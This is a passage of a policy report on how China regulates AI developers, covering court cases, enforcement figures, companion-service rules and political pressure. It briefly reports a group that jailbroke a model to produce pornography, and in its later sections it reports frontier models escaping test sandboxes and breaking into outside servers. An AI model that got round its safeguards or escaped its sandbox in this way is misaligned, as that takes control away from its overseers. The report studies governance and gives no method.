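*AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court found the two defendants knew about the Interim Measures, as industry insiders, but neither carried out a security assessment nor filed the service. Their review mechanism checked only the characters' background descriptions, not what users and the model wrote, and the court treated that as a breach of the Interim Measures. The judges therefore considered whether the review worked, so a developer can expect little credit for a token one.

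But the court did not convict them of skipping a review, and a test would hardly have told them anything new. They had written instructions that invited explicit content. The service would almost certainly have failed the official procedure too, since only 71 percent of these chats were acceptable and the pass mark is 90 percent. (Chats with paying customers aren't the same as answers to test questions, but the gap is large.)

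The defence disputed both the intent and the harm. Zhou Xiaoyang, one defendant's lawyer, argued that the prompts were meant to make the characters livelier and that the foreign model was already prone to sexual replies. Zhou reasonably asked for experiments to see whether the same prompts would always lead to pornography, which would help separate the developer's influence from that of the model and the users. Still, the court cited evidence that the model would not have kept generating obscene content without the repeated changes, and the wording of the prompts makes an innocent purpose hard to believe.

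The defence had a better case on harm, because the chats were private and no user faced charges. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned why the law should punish the people who helped but not the users. Zhu Wei of the China University of Political Science and Law replied in effect that a profit-driven platform of this scale is no longer a private matter.

The authorities struggled to classify the offence. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) reports that police detained the developer for producing obscene material, prosecutors eventually charged the developer with disseminating it, and the district court convicted the developer of producing it. According to etnet's *內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026), the court accepted that private chats lacked the typical features of dissemination but held that the developers had substantial control over what the model wrote.

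The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it to consider expert evidence on the technology. It held a second hearing on 21 May. Its final ruling, on 3 December 2026, changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit and left both sentences unchanged. The district court's reasoning about production depended on how the developers had shaped the model. If a private chat can also count as dissemination, prosecutors may be able to charge a company that knowingly offers such a model without having altered it.

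### The Zhejiang case

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, reached a similar result in a case with six defendants. The leader, a former core AI programmer at a large Chinese games company, came across a foreign pornographic chatbot in July 2024 and decided to build one. The group jailbroke an existing model, meaning they got round its built-in safety limits, and wrote character cards to set up sexual scenes. Customers could spend points to turn the conversation into pictures. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025, and police had arrested all six by September.

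It generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones. Investigators sampled 12,500 of the stills and classed over 9,000 as obscene, along with more than 5,000 of the animations. Revenue was only about 170,000 yuan ($24,000), less than a twentieth of what AlienChat collected. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the six still received prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, plus fines. Nobody appealed.

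The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants "substantive control" over the output. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that technical neutrality is no defense to a crime. But Zhu wanted some restraint in sentencing, because a model can generate thousands of pictures with little effort, and counting them the way courts count magazines or films would exaggerate the crime.

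These defendants had deliberately removed safety limits that someone else had built in. The judgment therefore gives developers a strong reason not to disable the safeguards of a model they build on, but it gives much less guidance on how hard they must search for weaknesses in their own models.

### When the company pays

Staff usually face civil claims only through their employer. Under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, the employer pays for harm that its staff cause in their work, and it can recover the money from an employee who acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

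A case about a chatbot's false statement best shows where courts limit liability. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. When the user objected, the chatbot's reply promised 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reported. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025, while Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.

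The promise did not bind the company because an AI system has no legal capacity to make an offer and the company had not authorised it to make one. On the harder question of the false address, the judges classed the chatbot's output as a service rather than a product. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* calls this the first such decision in China. If the output had been a product, the developer might have had to pay for harm from a defect even without being at fault. Because it is a service, a user must prove both that the developer was at fault and that actual harm followed. This user could prove neither, and the company had warned people that answers might be inaccurate and used accuracy measures common in the industry. The court also warned that liability without fault could hold back innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for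 AI hallucinations*.

Some lawyers had expected harsher liability than the Hangzhou ruling imposed. *A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023) described liability under the Interim Measures as based on outcomes and argued that regulators wanted to slow generative AI down. The ruling rejected outcome-based liability, at least for ordinary mistakes.

Developers have lost other civil cases. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a 2024 judgment that an AI platform infringed copyright by generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (OECD, 2026) records that a court ordered the providers of a tool for writing fake product recommendations to stop and pay 100,000 yuan for unfair competition. China Daily reported that they had sold memberships for 40 to 168 yuan. In privacy cases, a company that has infringed someone's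 rights must prove that it was not at fault, and good records of an assessment would help it do so.

### Does personal liability lead to testing?

The usual argument for punishing staff personally is that a company can absorb a fine more easily than a person can. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the state broadcaster that responsibility used to stop at the platform, the company or the post and now reaches the individual. In Zhi's view, only personal responsibility makes cybersecurity staff truly diligent.

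The arithmetic partly supports Zhi. In a serious case under Article 69, a hypothetical company with annual revenue of 10 billion yuan might be fined 2 million yuan, and its safety manager, who earns 1 million, might be fined 200,000. The company would lose 0.02 percent of its revenue, while the manager would lose a fifth of their salary. The company could quietly reimburse the manager for the fine, but not for a prison sentence or a ban from senior posts. How often regulators impose such fines matters as much as their size.

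Personal liability may also help staff who want to test, because a manager can argue for delaying a launch by telling colleagues that it might bring a personal fine. Test results, warnings to users and a record of problems fixed would help to show that the manager took reasonable care. The Hangzhou ruling suggests that courts will take such evidence into account, but the defendant there was a company, and a regulator may be less receptive when the case is against a manager.

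There is very little direct evidence that fear of personal punishment leads developers' staff to test their models, and no employee has publicly said that it did. The closest evidence is in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, which cites a Beijing News report on how developers reacted to the arrests. Some had lengthened their lists of sensitive words, upgraded their firewalls and invited users to test whether their filters stopped pornography and violence.

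That is consistent with Zhi's argument, but the report is second-hand, names no company and quotes nobody on their motives. The national standard had also taken effect two months before the article appeared, so companies that wanted their services listed had to do much of this work anyway. Even if the arrests were the cause, the developers improved their defences against the kind of content that had sent people to prison, and the article gives no sign that anyone began testing for other dangers.

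The convictions in the two cases give an engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba almost no reason to test a model for help with pathogens, because all eight people had set out to make a model generate pornography and charged money for it. China is not known to have punished anyone for omitting a test for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A prosecutor would struggle to bring such a case, since no law makes it an offence to skip these tests.

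Personal liability could discourage voluntary testing for frontier risks, because much of it depends on what people knew. Under Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, a provider that discovers "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in its service must act immediately, tell users and report to the authorities. If it doesn't and harm results, the persons in charge face fines of up to 1 million yuan in the worst cases. It is unclear whether a model's ability to plan a cyberattack counts as one of these "other risks", but a cautious lawyer might still point out that the company has no such duty until someone runs the test. If the model later did serious harm, the test report would also be evidence of what the managers knew.

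This reasoning is less attractive if managers take the risk of a disaster seriously. Chinese criminal law punishes some negligent offences against public safety, and after mass deaths prosecutors might well try to apply one of these to a developer. Managers who had chosen not to test for dangers would then be in a weak position. But this threat is remote and has not been tried in court, whereas an alarming test result causes trouble for managers within days.

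## How likely is enforcement, and what does it cost?

Chinese regulators act against thousands of AI products but seldom announce fines. In September 2026 they published two cases of companies that had skipped a security assessment, and neither involved a fine. Developers have more to fear from losing access to the market than from being fined.

### From private guidance to suspension

The mildest tool is private guidance. An official tells a company what to fix, and usually nobody outside hears about it. The CAC made a rare disclosure of such guidance in its July 2026 notice on its AI campaign. The Zhejiang office had companies improve how well their filters judge meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat old tests to check that a change hasn't broken anything. The police also send risk-warning letters, and had sent 76 by July 2026, according to etnet's *公安部：今年已偵辦網絡謠言案件8000多宗，清理違法有害信息逾50萬條*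 (2026).

A summons (约谈, *yuētán*) is more serious. Officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and expect them to fix it. An order to correct the problem is more formal and often comes with a warning, which counts as a penalty under Chinese law. Officials may also name the company publicly. In May 2025 a state cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for illegally collecting personal data, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

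Fines come next, on the scales described in the previous section. More severe penalties are removal from app stores, which cuts off most new customers, and suspension of the service. Officials don't have to take these steps one at a time. In November 2025 they summoned the operators of a batch of apps without AI labels, set deadlines, and removed apps from stores or shut them down, as MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) describes.

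Most companies that the CAC summons never pay a fine. In 2025 its local branches summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, or about one fine for every eleven summonses, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These totals cover all online enforcement, including data leaks and illegal posts, so the ratio for AI could be quite different. In the city of Changsha, regulators held 259 enforcement interviews that year and penalised 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*.

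The police seem more willing than the CAC to open a formal case. By July 2026 they had handled 947 administrative cases on online information security and summoned companies only 108 times. A developer with poor data security may therefore be more likely to face a formal case, rather than just a talk, if the police find the problem before the CAC does.

### What regulators have punished

The CAC's list of ten typical cases, published on 15 September 2026, includes two about AI services. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several large models through an "API transfer station", without doing the required security assessment. The local office warned the company and ordered it to correct this and deal strictly with the staff responsible. A company in Sichuan ran a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat without labelling the output or meeting the assessment requirements.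 Officials ordered it to take the program offline.

Six of the other eight cases ended in fines, and officials also fined the responsible manager in two of the six. In one of those two, a hospital in Henan had a weak password in its medical check-up system. Officials ordered a full repair, then came back and found 700 remaining vulnerabilities and an expired firewall licence. They then fined both the hospital and the manager.

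The CAC chose these cases for publicity, so they aren't a representative sample. But if it wanted to deter others, it would presumably have included any recent heavy fine for a skipped assessment. The Jiangsu company also hadn't built the models it offered. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a newsletter from an association of privacy professionals, reports that Shanghai regulators found several generative AI platforms that had skipped mandatory assessments. None of these reports names a leading model developer that launched without review.

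Much larger numbers come from enforcement campaigns, in which regulators pursue one kind of violation intensively for a few months. The CAC ran campaigns against AI misuse in 2025 and 2026.

| Campaign | AI products | Illegal or harmful items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 2026, first phase | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
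| 2026, second phase | over 2,400 websites and apps | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |

The 2025 figures come from CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), and those for the second phase of 2026 come from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The fourfold rise in products from the first phase of 2025 to the first phase of 2026 may reflect stricter enforcement, but there were also far more AI products to find.

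Unfiled models were the first of seven targets in the opening phase of the 2026 campaign, which also covered weak safety filtering and poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The CAC did not break down the 14,000 products by violation, so how many were unfiled is unknown. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes all of them as removed, but the Chinese notice uses a vaguer word, 处置 ("dealt with"), which could include products that stayed online after a correction.

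Many of these products were probably minor. During the 2025 campaign, Shanghai alone took down about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The examples published in September 2026 included platforms whose AI characters had sexual profile pictures or conversations. Operators that refused to fix the problem faced warnings, penalties or removal of their apps, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng*.

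Labelling rules have also led to many penalties. Since September 2025, China has required visible or embedded labels on AI-generated content. TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reported action against 13,421 accounts in February 2026. By May, more than 98,000 accounts had been removed, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). These penalties fell on people who post content, so they provide little evidence about how developers test.

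Regulators have also pursued a major developer over AI-content labels. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and announced strict penalties for the staff responsible. The officials gave no details of those penalties (AsiaOne, *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*).

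None of these figures measures the chance of detection, because nobody has counted the services that broke the rules unnoticed. The chance must vary a lot between violations and between products. An inspector can find a missing label just by opening the app and generating a picture. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store added a special check for filings and labels, and the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo began rechecking apps they already listed. An unfiled chatbot from a well-known company would have trouble passing these checks, but a website like the ones in the Jiangsu case avoids them because it doesn't need an app store.

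### The companion-service rules

China's rules on AI companions are the clearest example of a rule changing products. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. They cover AI that imitates a human personality and offers ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service bots, study tools and work assistants are exempt if they don't offer that kind of interaction.

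A provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office before launch. It must do so again after a significant technical change, or when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report covers how the provider identifies and responds to users in extreme distress, how long people use the service, and how the provider protects children and elderly people. A tester could not learn most of this by sampling the model's answers. App stores must check that the provider has completed the assessment and filing.

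The measures also require changes to the product:

- Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or virtual family member, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.
- Providers must identify minors and give them a separate mode with time limits and parental controls.
- Users who show signs of dependence must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
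- If a user's life appears to be in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The December 2025 draft was harder to comply with than the final version. It covered all "human-like" AI and required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as a user having suicidal thoughts. The final version narrowed the scope and replaced the takeover with a weaker duty to intervene, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Concordia had expected officials to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale.

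Industry comment probably contributed. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, says some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies (*Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star). But officials also tightened the draft by adding the complete ban on virtual partners for minors and the consent rule for under-14s.

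*'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down companion services that summer. Adults lost their companions too, although the ban on virtual partners covers only minors. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, which specialises in AI characters and stories.

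The companies therefore withdrew more than the ban required. Cost is a plausible reason. To keep this one function, a company running a general chatbot with a huge audience would have to find the minors among its users, watch for signs of dependence and prepare for emergencies, so closing the function was simpler. The rules reduced the risk on these apps because companies removed the function, not because they tested it better.

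Some of the risk may have moved to other apps. A Shanghai resident told the host of *Cognitive Revolution*'s 2026 podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* that the rules were mostly about the biggest services and that people who wanted a racier companion could still find one in another app.

### An expected-cost example

The maximum fine under the companion measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. A company the size of ByteDance would hardly notice it. A hypothetical company shows why the measures can still matter. It wants to launch a companion service and is deciding whether to skip the assessment. The fine below is the legal maximum, and the other figures are assumptions:

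- The fine is 200,000 yuan.
- The chance that regulators catch the company is 50 percent.
- Each week off the market costs 1 million yuan.
- The assessment costs 500,000 yuan in staff and computing, and delays the launch by eight weeks.

Doing the assessment first costs 500,000 + 8 × 1 million = 8.5 million yuan, nearly all of it from the delay. If the company skips the assessment, its expected cost depends on what regulators do when they catch it. In the two suspension cases below, the company must also pay for the assessment before it can return.

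| Penalty if caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine only | 0.2 million yuan | 0.1 million yuan |
| Maximum fine and 8 weeks offline | 8.7 million yuan | 4.35 million yuan |
| Maximum fine and 26 weeks offline | 26.7 million yuan | 13.35 million yuan |

The fine alone is no deterrent, since its expected cost is about 1/85 of the cost of the assessment. A 26-week suspension is enough to make skipping the assessment the worse choice.

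An eight-week suspension is too short to deter companies from skipping the assessment. If regulators only keep the service closed until it passes, the company suffers roughly the same delay it would have had anyway, and with a 50 percent chance of detection, it avoids the delay half the time. At that detection rate, a suspension has to last more than 16 weeks to deter, compared with a little under nine weeks at 90 percent. Quick detection of unfiled services can therefore greatly reduce the need for long suspensions, which makes the app-store checks important.

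A larger fine would not necessarily make the assessment worth its cost. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst content violations, but the expected cost of that maximum here is 5 million, less than the 8.5 million for the assessment.

Suspension deters small businesses less. Suppose a website loses only 10,000 yuan for each week offline, with the other assumptions unchanged. The assessment would cost 580,000 yuan, while skipping the assessment would have an expected cost of 480,000, even with the maximum fine and 26 weeks offline. This difference may help explain why regulators keep finding unfiled services at the edges of the market.

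The example leaves out the company's later dealings with regulators. A developer that plans more products will need their cooperation again, and officials who distrust it could take longer to review its next application. That delay could easily cost more than the original suspension.

Even a very large company may have to wait for access to the Chinese market, as Apple did. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024, about 20 months before it completed the Chinese filing for iPhones. The filing probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Apple also arranged to use Alibaba's Qwen models in China. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* quotes the analyst Liu Dingding, who cautioned that registration did not mean an immediate launch.

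### Why regulators hold back

Officials who can close a service don't necessarily want to. Nathan Labenz, who hosts Cognitive Revolution, spoke to AI companies on a visit to China in July 2026 and learned that they were in touch with the government at least weekly, and some staff perhaps daily. He thinks officials impress their superiors both by keeping a clean safety record and by having successful companies in their area that don't face undue delays.

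This account relies on anonymous conversations, and Labenz was unsure whether companies would tell a foreign visitor that regulators were making things too difficult for them. But other people describe similar motives. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that the Party needs economic growth for its legitimacy and doesn't want AI rules to stall growth or scare away investment. Jiang Tianjiao, a professor at Fudan University, said China doesn't want strict rules to weaken companies' incentives to innovate.

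An official's two aims often agree. A chatbot that insults the Party would embarrass both the regulator and the company, so both want to find the problem before launch. The aims conflict when a test would delay a promising product and the harm it checks for is unlikely to cause a scandal soon. An official who holds up a model to check whether it can help with a weapon causes a visible delay but gets little credit for preventing an attack.

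Frequent contact between regulators and companies also makes the small number of fines hard to interpret. Regulators may be tolerating violations, or they may be getting companies to fix them privately before a penalty is necessary.

### Lenient until a shock, or always in touch?

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that enforcement is lenient until a political shock and abrupt after one. Abiri and Huang describe a related pattern in China's internet economy. Some Chinese scholars call its early years the "illegal rise", when companies pushed at the limits of the rules and the government tolerated or even supported them. As companies kept pushing, the government turned to prevention and control, especially where the political stakes were high.

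A recent shock involved self-driving cars. Chinese carmakers expected the government to approve certain autonomous systems in 2025 and had begun preparing for mass production. That March, three university students died in a crash while using Xiaomi's assisted-driving mode, and regulators slowed the approvals.

On the other view, constant contact makes most formal penalties unnecessary. Officials tell companies what they want, companies do it because they will need approval again, and a fine means this process has failed. Labenz's account of incremental model releases comes close to this view. Companies and regulators seemed to be in such close contact that most updates did not need the full procedure.

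Both views predict few fines in ordinary times, so counting fines can't show which is right. Knowing what officials had said to a company before they punished it would be more useful. If Zhang is right, regulators should sometimes punish conduct they had long known about and tolerated, and good relations should give a company little protection after a shock. If regulators instead get companies to comply mainly through contact with them, private correspondence should contain many requests for changes that companies then made before launch, and penalties should fall mainly on companies that ignored such requests or had little contact with officials.

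The public evidence for the contact view is mixed. The Henan hospital and the AI-character platforms fit it, since they received harsher treatment after failing to fix known problems. ByteDance fits it less well. It is surely among the companies regulators talk to most, yet it was still breaking the labelling rules almost eight months after they took effect. The mild response suggests officials were not trying to make an example of it, but talking had not been enough to make it comply.

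The companion rules don't look much like a sudden crackdown either. Companies had a draft about seven months before the rules took effect, though users lost their companions with little warning. Yolanda Ma, an AI governance specialist whom Fu interviewed, linked the rules to suicides in the United States among young people who had used AI companions. By her account, Chinese officials acted to prevent a shock at home.

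The contact view seems to be the better guide for routine matters such as filters and labels, especially for large developers. But none of these cases followed a major AI disaster in China, so we can't tell from them how regulators would behave after one. Zhang could be right about how they would respond, even if daily contact keeps penalties low in the meantime.

A developer that takes the possibility seriously should not judge its exposure by today's fines. In the earlier example, a 1 percent chance of losing five years of business would cost an expected 2.6 million yuan, 26 times the maximum fine. That gives managers a reason to test for whatever might set off the shock, if they think testing would prevent it and expect to still be in charge when it comes.

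## How does political pressure reach a developer?

China's leaders tell officials what to worry about, and officials turn those concerns into plans, technical guidance and private advice. The leaders seldom tell a company what to test. In 2025 and 2026 they gave instructions both to keep AI under human control and to build and spread it quickly. The demand for speed has reached developers largely intact, but the warnings about control have lost most of their practical content by the time developers receive them.

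### From a speech to a company

A new priority often appears first in a leader's speech or at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials. Ministries then write plans, and regulators and standards committees turn the plans into guidance. Officials raise this guidance with companies, for instance when a company applies for a filing.

The Politburo's session on 25 April 2025 was its first on AI since 2018. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, much of what Xi Jinping asked for concerned growth: home-grown chips and basic software, more uses of AI in industry, and help for companies through taxes, procurement and financing. On safety, he wanted faster work on laws and ethical guidelines, and systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. Concordia considered this unusually specific for such a high-level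 document. But none of these systems is a test that a developer runs before release.

After the session, the CAC published an expanded AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025 with a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. So within about a year of the session, developers had a duty concerning loss of control, but a company could meet it by being able to stop an agent, without testing what its model can do.

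The order of events doesn't prove that Xi's speech caused the policy, since the framework's first edition had already described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, seven months before the session. Experts and standards officials evidently had the idea before the leadership took it up. Some experts also go directly to companies. On 3 April 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, told an audience at Alibaba that existential risk from AI was more critical than national and military security. Two weeks later Alibaba and a state standards institute published a long report on language models. Its safety chapter dealt mostly with domestic compliance and did not discuss catastrophic risks, but they had presumably written most of the report before Lu spoke, so it is weak evidence of whether the talk persuaded anyone.

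An instruction can also change as it is carried out. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a domestic institute that would test advanced models. Instead, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 and does no testing of its own. Some months later it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website.

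Zhipu's share listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 provides a rare company account of content control as a business risk. According to the New York Times article in The Star, Zhipu warned investors about the burden of complying with at least half a dozen sets of AI rules. The rules made it responsible for keeping out illegal information, and it could not promise that regulators would always find it compliant.

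Researchers from the Asia Society visited the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation and that loss of control of AI systems was largely absent from their priorities. No developer is publicly known to have added a safety test because of a political leader's speech.

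### What the later statements asked for

In late January 2026 Xi told officials from across the country that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, but that China must not let it "spiral out of control". He asked them to anticipate problems and act early. An official could apply that instruction to almost any problem, from job losses to a model that escapes human control.

Xi was more specific at the Shanghai conference on 17 July. He asked countries to become more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable", according to the English version of his speech, *Full text* (Xi, 2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* adds that he wanted AI to "always remain under human control" and pointed to both intrinsic and derivative risks. Kristy Loke, who wrote part of the Asia Society's account, interprets these as risks from inside and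 outside the AI system, and sees an overlap with Western worries about misaligned models and misuse. Xi also called for risk assessments, early warning and emergency response, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026), though he was mainly addressing governments.

A week later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, came closer to addressing developers. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The commentary, signed Zhong Yan, asked the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently, fit their models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It also blamed the accident on the American approach of leaving AI development to the market.

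On September 1, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. On September 13, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the CAC's magazine. Chen wanted firm Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety and regular guides to help companies and government departments avoid risks, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He also wanted faster research on chips, software frameworks and the basic principles of AI.

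Chen named two American models as cyber threats, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. But in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had escaped from a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. A manager at Moonshot could read Chen's essay as a warning about foreign products and see no request to test the company's own.

The most alarming language came in a *Qiushi* essay of 16 November, signed Qing Yuan. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's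 own view, and that the Chinese term could mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The editors published the passage again in a shorter extract eleven days later, so they at least didn't consider it a mistake.

The essay's proposals are much milder than its warnings. Qing Yuan wants governments to share tools for tracing software flaws and spotting deepfakes, set red lines, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Qing Yuan also wants international cooperation to begin with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not call for slowing down or propose new duties for developers.

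### The demand for speed

The leadership sets numerical targets for its economic demands. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI to reach 70 percent of the economy and society within two years, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language. At the July 2026 conference Xi promoted the "AI Plus" policy of using AI in farming, factories, hospitals and schools. Officials can report progress on adoption every quarter, but nobody has set a comparable target for finding dangerous abilities in models.

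Graylin reports that superiors consistently judge local leaders on four things: jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Forbidden political content threatens social stability, but a model's ability to help make a pathogen affects none of the four until someone uses it.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project expects local governments to put growth first, as many did in the 1990s and 2000s when they let factories break environmental rules. This comparison is a little too pessimistic for content safety, which local officials do enforce. It seems more apt for risks that nobody measures.

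National champions can also resist political pressure. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Graylin thinks its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. Such a company has to listen to the government, but officials would find it embarrassing to delay its next model. The industry has won concessions before. The 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required all training data to comply with China's information controls, which could have set companies back by months. The final version applied the controls only to the outputs of models that the public could use.

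Self-reliance can also weaken safety review, because adapting models to Chinese chips takes time that engineers could spend on other work, including testing. Several people in the industry told Graylin that American limits on chip exports make laboratories cut corners on safety. They want those limits lifted, so they have a reason to make this claim, but it could still be true.

The leadership has also made it awkward for a Chinese developer to propose slowing down. In September 2026, the heads of three American companies called for moderating frontier development. China Daily described their call as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times compared Anthropic's proposal to a Cold War playbook, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese lab head who made the same proposal a week later would have been supporting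 an idea that state media had just portrayed as a way to preserve American dominance.

### Pressure outside ordinary law

The best-known warning to Chinese technology executives concerned financial regulation, not AI. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators for holding back innovation. Within two weeks the regulators summoned him and halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, by his payments company, Ant Group. Ma then stayed out of public view for about three months. In 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

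Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant, which arranged a great deal of consumer lending while carrying little of the risk. But they had known about its business for years, and the timing suggests that Ma's speech prompted them to act. Executives learned to avoid challenging the authorities in public rather than to test products carefully, because neither the lending risk nor the speech had to do with a product's safety before release.

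Limits on travel have affected AI staff more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal details of China's progress, or that American authorities would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports, apparently also to protect secrets. Such limits probably make safety work harder, because researchers miss chances to learn testing methods from colleagues abroad.

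Before July 2026, according to press reports that Graylin cites, officials also met privately with large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai nevertheless said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights. Graylin suggests that these leaders may not have known about the talks, that officials may have disagreed, or that the plan may have been narrower than the reports implied. The Commerce Ministry's export controls followed in October. In this case, private pressure led to a written rule within a few months, but the aim was to keep valuable technology under Chinese control.

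These episodes show how much the authorities can do to a company or its staff without first bringing a court case. They could use the same methods to demand tests for weapons or loss-of-control risks, though there is no public record of them doing so.

### What do officials mean by "loss of control"?

Some foreign readers suspect that when Chinese officials warn of AI getting out of control, they mean that the Party might lose control of society. Others think they mean what a Western safety researcher would mean, an AI system that its operators can't stop. The difference matters to developers because existing censorship tests address the first fear but do almost nothing about the second.

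Chen's essay is the best evidence for the suspicious reading. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) translates the first of the six risks he listed as AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He explained that hostile forces would use AI to make political rumours cheaply and in bulk. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, cites Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks Chen was telling Chinese technology companies that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety agreement. People close to the regulators also told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

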